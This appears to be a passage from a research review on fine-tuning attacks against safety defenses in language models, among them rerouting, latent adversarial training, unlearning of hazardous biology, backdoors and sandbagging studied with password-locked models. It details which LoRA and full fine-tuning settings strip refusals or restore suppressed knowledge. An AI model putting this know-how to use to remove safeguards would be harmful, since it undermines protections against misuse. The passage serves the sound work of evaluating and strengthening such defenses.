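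The two figures do not come from the same attacks on the same models, so their ratio does not measure how much any one paper exaggerates. Outside testers also have an incentive to find failures, and developers have an incentive to stop looking for them. The outside figure is still the better guide to what an attacker would face, because attackers also have an incentive to find failures.

The inflated claims about thousands of fine-tuning steps did not come from the work on RR and LAT, which were designed mainly to resist jailbreaks. But if outsiders have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps for any defense, including those that train against fine-tuning directly, there is little reason to expect more from RR and LAT, which do not.

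## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

Someone attacking a downloaded model can train all of its weights or only a LoRA adapter. LoRA needs much less memory, so more people can run it. A defense that stopped only LoRA would therefore still keep out many attackers. Stopping only full fine-tuning would keep out very few, because anyone with the hardware for it can use LoRA instead.

TAR has roughly this weakness, since the two LoRA attacks in its developers' tests largely broke it. TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning, so its developers could try adding LoRA to the simulation. RR and LAT don't simulate fine-tuning, so if LoRA and full fine-tuning affect them differently, the cause must be how the attacks change the weights.

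### Rank, layers and step size

A rank-16 LoRA adapter can change a layer's output only by combining the same 16 directions. Lee and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from six models with rank-16 adapters, so this is enough to undo standard refusal training. Undoing a defense that alters more of the model might require a higher-rank change.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) provides some evidence, from a different kind of attack, that rank can limit what training achieves. It finds that a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger, is harder to plant with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and recommends a low rank for this reason. But a backdoor attacker corrupts someone else's training data, so the backdoor presumably competes with the ordinary task for the adapter's few directions, whereas in harmful fine-tuning all the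 examples can push towards compliance. The paper also finds LoRA more vulnerable than full fine-tuning to untargeted poisoning, so a low rank is not protective in general.

LoRA also changes only the matrices that have adapters. This can matter, since Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after five harmful examples in the earlier experiment that froze its lower 18 layers. However, Hossain and colleagues put adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. These include the matrices that RR changes in layers 0 to 20, so LoRA's restriction to matrices with adapters does not protect RR.

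The learning rate probably matters more than either of these. With Adam, the first step of full fine-tuning moves an entry of $W$ by about the learning rate $\eta$. LoRA starts with $B$ at zero and small random numbers in $A$, and its first step moves each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$. Each entry of $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products. If the entries of $A$ are around 0.01 in size, then at rank 16

$$|(BA)_{ij}|\le 16\times0.01\times\eta=0.16\,\eta$$

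so LoRA moves the weight at most about a sixth as far. Training programs usually multiply $BA$ by a constant as well, which was 2 in the attacks by Che and colleagues. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The gap narrows further once training has also enlarged $A$.

Full fine-tuning has an advantage over LoRA at the same learning rate, which researchers often partly offset by giving LoRA a higher one. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that, at the same learning rate, supervised harmful fine-tuning with LoRA preserved more general ability than full fine-tuning but was a less effective attack. We would expect both results if LoRA had simply changed the model less.

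*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varied the rank of a LoRA attack and tested two learning rates, one five times the other. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over three sets of harmful requests, for a supervised baseline and three defenses, including the paper's own, PATCHER.

| Model's defense | Rank 32, lower rate | Rank 128, lower rate | Rank 32, higher rate |
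| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised baseline | 1.3% | 8.9% | 67.5% |
| Vaccine | 16.5% | 51.0% | 78.7% |
| Booster | 0.4% | 12.0% | 62.7% |
| PATCHER | 0.7% | 10.3% | 61.0% |

Increasing the learning rate fivefold had a much larger effect than increasing the rank fourfold. The effect of rank may itself come partly from larger steps, because the sum above has four times as many terms at rank 128 as at rank 32. At the lower learning rate and rank 32, Booster and the baseline both look almost perfect, so that attack was too weak to test either. None of these models was defended with RR or LAT, but a LoRA attack that fails against RR at one learning rate would still be poor evidence that RR resists LoRA.

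### Can a low-rank attack reverse RR?

RR is itself usually a low-rank change. Zou and colleagues trained it with LoRA adapters, and Che and colleagues did the same at rank 16 when they used RR to suppress biology knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) also used adapters and the same two target layers, but rerouting its models took 500 steps instead of the original 150.

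Subtracting RR's $BA$ from each matrix restores the original model, so a rank-16 attack can represent the exact removal of a rank-16 RR.

The original model still refuses harmful requests, so the attacker also needs some change $C$ that removes the refusals. The combined change satisfies

$$\text{rank}(C-BA)\le\text{rank}(C)+\text{rank}(BA)$$

If $C$ needed only rank 2, then rank 18 would be enough for both. A rank of 2 would fit what Lee and colleagues found when they deleted the two strongest directions from short attacks. Hossain and colleagues searched over ranks from 8 to 64.

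One hypothesis is that a LoRA attack of modest rank is enough to reverse RR. The algebra shows that a suitable adapter exists, but gradient descent may not find it, because any change that makes the harmful answers likely lowers the training loss, whether or not it restores the original activations. Full fine-tuning can also make any change that LoRA can, so the hypothesis gives no reason to think LoRA works better.

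The unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues are weak evidence that unlearning done with LoRA may be easier to undo. The researchers used LoRA for three of their eight methods (RR and two others). After the strongest tampering attack on the best version from each method, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the three LoRA-trained models and between 0.36 and 0.65 for the other five, compared with 0.70 for the original Llama.

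This is what we would expect if low-rank defenses were easier to reverse. But the eight methods also use different losses and train different layers, and RR's 0.66 is only a point above the highest score in the other group. The strongest attack on each model may not have used LoRA, either. A proper test would train RR twice on the same data, once with adapters and once on all the weights, then attack both versions at several ranks with the learning rate tuned for each.

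### TamperBench and the utility bound

TamperBench (Hossain et al.) removes much of the learning-rate problem by giving each kind of attack its own 40 trials on every model, with learning rates spanning a factor of a thousand. Averaged over the 21 models, the best harmful full fine-tuning runs within the utility bound scored 0.82 on StrongREJECT, and the best LoRA runs scored 0.81. LoRA might have been at a slight disadvantage, because its 40 trials also had to cover the choice of rank.

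In an earlier version of the benchmark, LoRA scored at least as high as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, with comparable or better general ability. This is weak evidence that LoRA is more effective, because two equally good methods that never tied would produce a split at least this uneven about 19% of the time, and the 14 may include ties. The earlier version also used far fewer harmful examples. I would treat the two methods as about equally effective once an attacker has tuned them.

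There is also little evidence that the rank limit weakens LoRA attacks. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues raised the best LoRA scores from around 0.63 to around 0.7 by using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, so the small dataset had been limiting the attack. Jailbreak-tuning, typically the most severe attack in the benchmark, also uses LoRA.

The averages are much less informative about RR and LAT, which are only two of the 21 models. If one method beat the other by 0.21 on RR and tied on every other model, the overall means would differ by 0.01. The worst-case scores don't separate the methods either, because each is the maximum over nine attacks. At least one attack brought RR and LAT above 0.74, but the scores don't show whether it trained an adapter or all the weights.

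The near-tie also depends on the utility bound. When Hossain and colleagues ignored general ability in selecting a run for Qwen3-8B, they picked a full fine-tuning run that cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The bound would have required at least 53%. In the earlier version, the same kind of selection picked a full fine-tuning run that cut the accuracy of a defended model, the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B, from 40% to almost zero, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

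Without the bound, we could compare a LoRA attack that produces a working assistant with a full fine-tuning attack that wrecks the model and still gets a high harmfulness score. A defender might then conclude that full fine-tuning is the greater threat when it has mainly done more damage to the model. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, larger rises in StrongREJECT tended to come with larger losses on MMLU-Pro (rank correlation −0.39). The correlation is moderate, so an attacker can often find settings that raise StrongREJECT without lowering MMLU-Pro much, but comparisons need to check both scores.

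### The paired runs by Che and colleagues

Che and colleagues attacked each refusal model (RR, LAT and the other seven versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct) once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Both attacks took eight steps and used the same 64 harmful examples, batch size and learning rate. This is the closest match between the two methods in these experiments, but it is not quite neutral because the same learning rate gives LoRA a smaller initial change to the weights, as the earlier calculation shows. If full fine-tuning did better on a given model, its larger steps could fully explain the difference.

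The analysis of these models uses only the more successful of a LoRA attack and a full fine-tuning attack on each model. It therefore measures what an attacker who tries both can achieve, but it doesn't show which of the two attacks RR or LAT resists better.

In the unlearning experiments, the most closely matched LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks again used 64 examples, the same batch size and 16 steps, but LoRA's learning rate was five times as high. This may be a fairer comparison, since LoRA needs a higher rate, although nobody tuned the two rates to make the attacks equally strong. The strongest tampering attack on each model raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.26 to 0.66 for the RR model and from 0.32 to 0.64 for a model that combined LAT with RMU. These are the highest accuracies across all the tampering methods, so we can't attribute the recovery to either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

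LoRA and full fine-tuning seem to exploit different weaknesses. Che and colleagues compared how the success of each attack varied across 65 unlearned models, most of them checkpoints from different stages of training. The models most vulnerable to LoRA were often not the most vulnerable to full fine-tuning, and the two methods' results were less alike than those of prompt attacks and attacks on activations. Full fine-tuning attacks also differed a good deal from one another, so some of the difference between the methods probably comes from the data and settings.

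It is worth trying both LoRA and full fine-tuning, because an evaluator who used only LoRA, perhaps to save compute, could miss a model that full fine-tuning breaks easily. The better of the two matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and a proprietary prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65.

### What follows about the number of steps

For the RR and LAT refusal models, at least one of LoRA and full fine-tuning succeeded within 16 steps. This result doesn't show when each method first succeeded, or whether either needed fewer steps than the other.

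The 16-step limit is less clear for the unlearned models. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning runs stayed within 16 steps, but their listed settings include LoRA runs of 50 steps and a full fine-tuning run of 25, so we can't assume that every maximum came from a run of 16 steps or fewer.

The most striking result from a short attack came from full fine-tuning, where a single step on a batch of 64 texts raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The shortest LoRA attacks on these models took 16 steps with batches of 8, so there is no matching LoRA run. LoRA might have done as well in one large step at a suitable learning rate. The attacks also differ much less in the number of examples (64 against 128) than in the number of steps.

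Jiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured how soon attacks began to succeed on models without an added defense. Their results don't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning succeeds in fewer steps, because their full fine-tuning and LoRA attacks used very different learning rates and tests for success. TamperBench doesn't show this either, because it selects runs by their final score, and the best LoRA and full fine-tuning runs on a model may have had very different lengths.

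To compare onsets, researchers would need to run both methods on the same RR or LAT model, tune the learning rate separately for each, and test the model after every step or two. The comparisons above would not show, for example, whether RR delays full fine-tuning more than LoRA when both attacks eventually reach the same score.

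## Rerouting and latent adversarial training used to suppress knowledge

Some researchers use RR and LAT for unlearning, to suppress what a model knows about a subject, usually biology that could help someone build a weapon. The losses are the same as before, but the harmful set consists of text on that subject, such as biology papers, instead of harmful answers. Fine-tuning tests of these models add evidence on how quickly an attacker can reverse rerouting. In these tests, the attack succeeds when the model answers exam questions correctly again, rather than when it complies with harmful requests.

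### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A model with refusal training can answer a harmful request but declines, while an unlearned model should try to answer and get it wrong. To undo unlearning, an attacker can train on ordinary documents instead of requests and answers, with every token as a target.

Compliance is a single tendency that applies to all kinds of requests, so a handful of examples can change it everywhere, but a handful of documents can't teach the thousands of separate facts that make up knowledge of a subject. If unlearning had erased those facts, an attacker would need data that cover them, and recovery would be slow. Fast recovery is therefore evidence that the model kept the facts and unlearning only blocked its access, since one small change to the weights could then restore access to all of them. Earlier research gave Sheshadri and colleagues reason to expect this,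 and some of it likened fine-tuning to a wrapper around unchanged abilities.

The scoring is also different. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions, and researchers usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so a refusal or nonsense later in the answer can't lower the score. This makes the attack easier than one on refusals, where a rerouted model has to write several coherent paragraphs to be useful to the attacker.

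A model can also do fairly well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three models that saw the options without the question scored between 50 and 55%, and there were 405 questions that all three got right. An unlearned model that climbs from 25% to 46% after an attack may therefore have regained only the ability to guess from the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions from their main test. They also used a second format, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to the text of each answer.

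### Recovery within 16 steps

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,600 biology texts to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia texts on which the model should stay the same. They saved eight checkpoints per method and compared the best one from each. To choose it, they used a score that rewards a loss of biology knowledge and penalizes a loss of general ability. If $w$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $u$ is general ability, and a prime marks the unlearned model, the score is

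$$\frac{(w-w')-(u-u')}{w-0.25}$$

A perfect method would reduce WMDP-Bio accuracy to chance, leave other abilities unchanged, and score 1. RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, while general ability, a weighted average of three tests, fell only from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is $(0.44-0.01)/0.45\approx0.96$, the highest of the eight methods.

The table shows the results of attacks on four of the models. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost to unlearning that the best tampering attack recovered.

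| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| RMU with LAT | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |

Prompts raised RR's accuracy by at most two points, but tampering raised it by 40. If only prompts had been tested, RR would have been rated the best of these defenses by a wide margin. TAR kept its accuracy low under both kinds of attack, but the model struggled to write fluent text and scored 0.12 on a conversation test where the original Llama scored 0.78, so its resistance is no more useful here than in the refusal experiments.

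LAT didn't help in this comparison. Tampering raised accuracy by 0.31 for RMU alone and by 0.32 for RMU with LAT, and the LAT version ended higher because it had started higher. The comparison covers one pair of models, and LAT depends a good deal on its settings, so better tuning might have helped.

Che and colleagues limited these attacks to 16 steps and 128 examples, and even the longer runs they list used only 400 examples. At the maximum length of 512 tokens each, 400 examples contain about 205,000 tokens, or 160 per test question. The attacker also had not chosen the texts to match the questions, so the models can't have learned most of the answers from this training data.

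A single fine-tuning step on 64 texts from the harmless part of the WMDP biology collection raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR must be one of the two exceptions, since no attack raised its accuracy above 0.36. RR is therefore either one of the six or the other exception.

A gain of 25 points from near chance brings accuracy to only about 0.5, and a model can score almost that by picking the longest answer. So the single step may have restored the model's ability to process biology exam questions without restoring much of its biology knowledge. The 0.66 that RR reached under the best attack is harder to explain this way, because it is well above what any of the three models scored from the answer options alone.

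### What LAT added in the 2024 relearning tests

The case for LAT as a protection against relearning goes back to Sheshadri and colleagues, who ran a much smaller attack in 2024. They used Zephyr-7B, an open model built on Mistral-7B, and two unlearning methods: RMU and a form of gradient ascent that trains the model to give a low probability to the text it should forget. They ran each method with and without LAT, three times each, on biology and on computer security.

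They attacked the model by training it for 20 steps on the same two examples, drawn at random from the text it was supposed to forget. They tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest score. On average, the attack closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models' scores for methods without LAT, and 59.9% for methods with LAT.

By this measure LAT helped, but the individual results suggest that it helped mostly by suppressing more knowledge initially. On computer security, accuracy rose by 0.066 both for RMU (0.284 to 0.350) and for RMU with LAT (0.244 to 0.310). The LAT version recovered a smaller share of its gap (35% against 45%) only because its gap was larger. On biology, gradient ascent rose from 0.374 to 0.630, slightly above the original model's 0.625. With LAT it rose from 0.269 to 0.554, a larger gain but a lower final accuracy.

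An attacker cares about the final accuracy, so a lower starting accuracy helps the defender. But this is different from slower relearning, and a few more steps might remove the benefit. The final accuracies are also uncertain. After relearning biology, RMU scored 0.503 and RMU with LAT scored 0.430, with standard errors of 0.058 and 0.074. The difference of 0.073 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be chance. For gradient ascent, the corresponding difference is nearly twice its standard error.

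Sheshadri and colleagues were surprised by how easily the models relearned from two examples, with or without LAT. Che and colleagues later found that LAT brought no advantage over RMU alone. Together, these results give only weak support to the idea that LAT makes suppressed knowledge harder to recover. Neither experiment tests the LAT models trained to refuse.

### RR against filtered training data

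If RR only hides knowledge, a model that never had the knowledge should behave differently under the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the unwanted biology. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training data. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

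They then applied RR, and RR with LAT, to the unfiltered model. Before any attack, RR and filtering protected about equally well. RR gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the options weren't shown.

The fine-tuning attack ran for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over a thousand times as much text as in the longest runs by Che and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times on each model, twice with LoRA and twice with full fine-tuning, and averaged the results. A model can learn a lot of new biology from that much text, so recovery alone would not show that the knowledge had been hidden. The filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover, served as the control. When trained on the same papers, they improved far more slowly than the models with RR.

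O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as the post-training defenses. Since the attack lasted 10,000 steps, this implies that models with RR, with or without LAT, had returned to the undefended model's level before about step 1,000, and possibly much earlier. The undefended model scored only 43% on the questions without shortcuts, compared with 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a model with RR needed to rise only 18 points above chance to match the undefended model.

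Harmless fine-tuning also undid RR. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, the protection from RR, with or without LAT, quickly disappeared, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. The articles were chosen without regard to biology, so they are very unlikely to have taught a model the answers. The models with RR must have kept most of their knowledge, and a general disturbance of the weights was enough to expose it. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could accidentally remove the protection.

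O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training data to be a bigger obstacle to attackers than computing time, which is cheap. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. This argument is reasonable for a filtered model but fails for a model with RR, because the attacker can use an encyclopedia as training data.

RR protected against one attack that filtering can't stop. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a paper abstract that contained the answer. Filtered models answered correctly from the abstracts, but filtered models with RR often failed to use them. Fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every defense they tried, including filtering with RR.

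### Why the comparison with filtering may not extend to refusals

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data was much less effective at preventing harmful compliance than at suppressing knowledge. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked both with prompts, changes to their activations and about 1,200 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it complied more readily with prompts that contained many examples of harmful answers.

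Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts to answer virology questions, and those facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas its willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular documents. That willingness can develop from the rest of the data, and a little fine-tuning can produce it.

RR did better here. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as effective on the 1.7B models, both alone and with LAT, but their assessment covers all the attacks together and doesn't give a step at which fine-tuning succeeded. The ranking of RR and filtering may therefore depend on whether the developer wants to suppress facts or compliance. The biology results don't show that RR must fail equally fast on refusals, or that filtering could replace it.

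There are still reasons to expect these results to carry over in part to harmful fine-tuning. RR uses the same loss in both cases, and the rapid recovery of biology knowledge shows that small weight changes can make rerouted activations usable again. Refusal training adds a second layer of protection, but harmful fine-tuning alone removes refusals quickly. However, harmful text covers many subjects and styles, so an attacker may need to repair more of the model's activations than they would to recover a single subject.

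### How long earlier attacks ran

O'Brien and colleagues also compared their attack with ten earlier works that used fine-tuning to bring out suppressed biology knowledge. The table gives the largest value that each of five works, including their own, used in any run.

| Work | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 |
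| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

Four of the ten earlier works ended their tests at 20 steps or fewer, and the longest test ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step. Some of the attacks succeeded long before the test ended. Test length matters mostly where a defense survived, since a 20-step test can't rule out a failure soon afterwards.

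The maxima in a row can also come from different runs, so multiplying them may overstate the largest attack. Che and colleagues, for example, used batches of 64 only for runs of one or two steps.

### A password lock that fine-tuning barely opened

One recent result suggests the opposite. It comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Researchers study this with password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Because they know the ability is there, they can measure exactly how much of it an attack brings out.

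Plain password locks are weak against fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations is often enough to recover the locked ability, even when the demonstrations cover only part of the subject. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) found the same for eleven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. On grade-school science questions, fine-tuning closed between 90 and 103% of the gap between the models' accuracy with and without the password.

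They then added RR to the lock on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of these models, so that it rerouted activations on questions without the password. Fine-tuning then closed at most 19% of the gap. The gap was 0.80 on the plain lock, so if adding RR left it about the same, the attack raised accuracy by no more than about 15 points. In the biology experiments by Che and colleagues, tampering had recovered 91% of what RR suppressed.

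The model still had the ability after RR. With the password, it scored within 0.04 of the original, and when Le and colleagues removed the RR adapter, they got back the plain password lock, which fine-tuning can open. So some change to the weights would restore the ability, but their fine-tuning run didn't find it.

Le and colleagues explain the strength of the combination with results from a different attack, which edits activations and leaves the weights alone. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the part of $h$ along $v$ with a fixed value $t$, taken from the model when it has the password:

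$$h\rightarrow h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t\,v$$

In the plain lock on Qwen2.5-1.5B, this value was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy jumped when the edit raised it to roughly 31, about 61% of the way. Setting it to 0 was usually not enough, while setting it to 68 recovered 98% of the gap. After RR, the same edit recovered nothing. A more flexible edit closely reproduced the unlocked activations but still failed, which suggests that later layers disrupted them again.

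This explains why fixed edits fail. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning should, because gradient steps can change the weights that do the disrupting.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of adding RR to a password lock, which Le and colleagues adopted. By Le and colleagues' account, it tested prompts, activation steering and fine-tuning on both kinds of lock and recommended fine-tuning. It found that only fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability to write code. So the two works seem to disagree on whether fine-tuning can get past RR.

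A short fine-tuning run could explain the low figure. Le and colleagues don't state how long they fine-tuned, but they built the locks with three passes through 160 to 240 questions. If the attack was similar in size, it used at most 720 examples, counting repeats. That would be more than most of the successful attacks on biology knowledge used, but a multiple-choice example may give the model much less to learn from. If the attack trained only on the correct letter, each example provided one target token, while a biology text can provide 512. The 720 examples would then provide about as many targets as a page or two of text.

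The same budget was presumably enough to break the plain lock, so RR did make the attack harder. The attack also had to get past both the lock and the rerouting, whereas the biology attacks faced only one obstacle. These results don't show how the model would have performed after several thousand steps.

The test format is a less likely explanation. When Le and colleagues repeated their activation edit on Hofstätter and colleagues' released model, they appeared to recover 89% of the gap by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's written answers were often incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when only coherent answers counted. Comparing letter probabilities therefore overstated the attack's success. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, its true recovery would be even lower than 19%.

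The format is more of a problem for the results in which RR failed. Che and colleagues measured recovery with multiple-choice questions, so a model that picks the right letter 66% of the time might still write nonsense when asked to explain its answer. O'Brien and colleagues' second format avoids some of the exam shortcuts, but it also only compares probabilities for given answers.

The two RR models, which both combine a password lock with RR, also responded very differently to the same activation edit. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap on the released model and −11% on the one that Le and colleagues built, meaning that the latter's accuracy fell slightly. The second model is evidently much harder to unlock, so the 19% may be due as much to how Le and colleagues trained that model, which has only 1.5 billion weights, as to RR in general.
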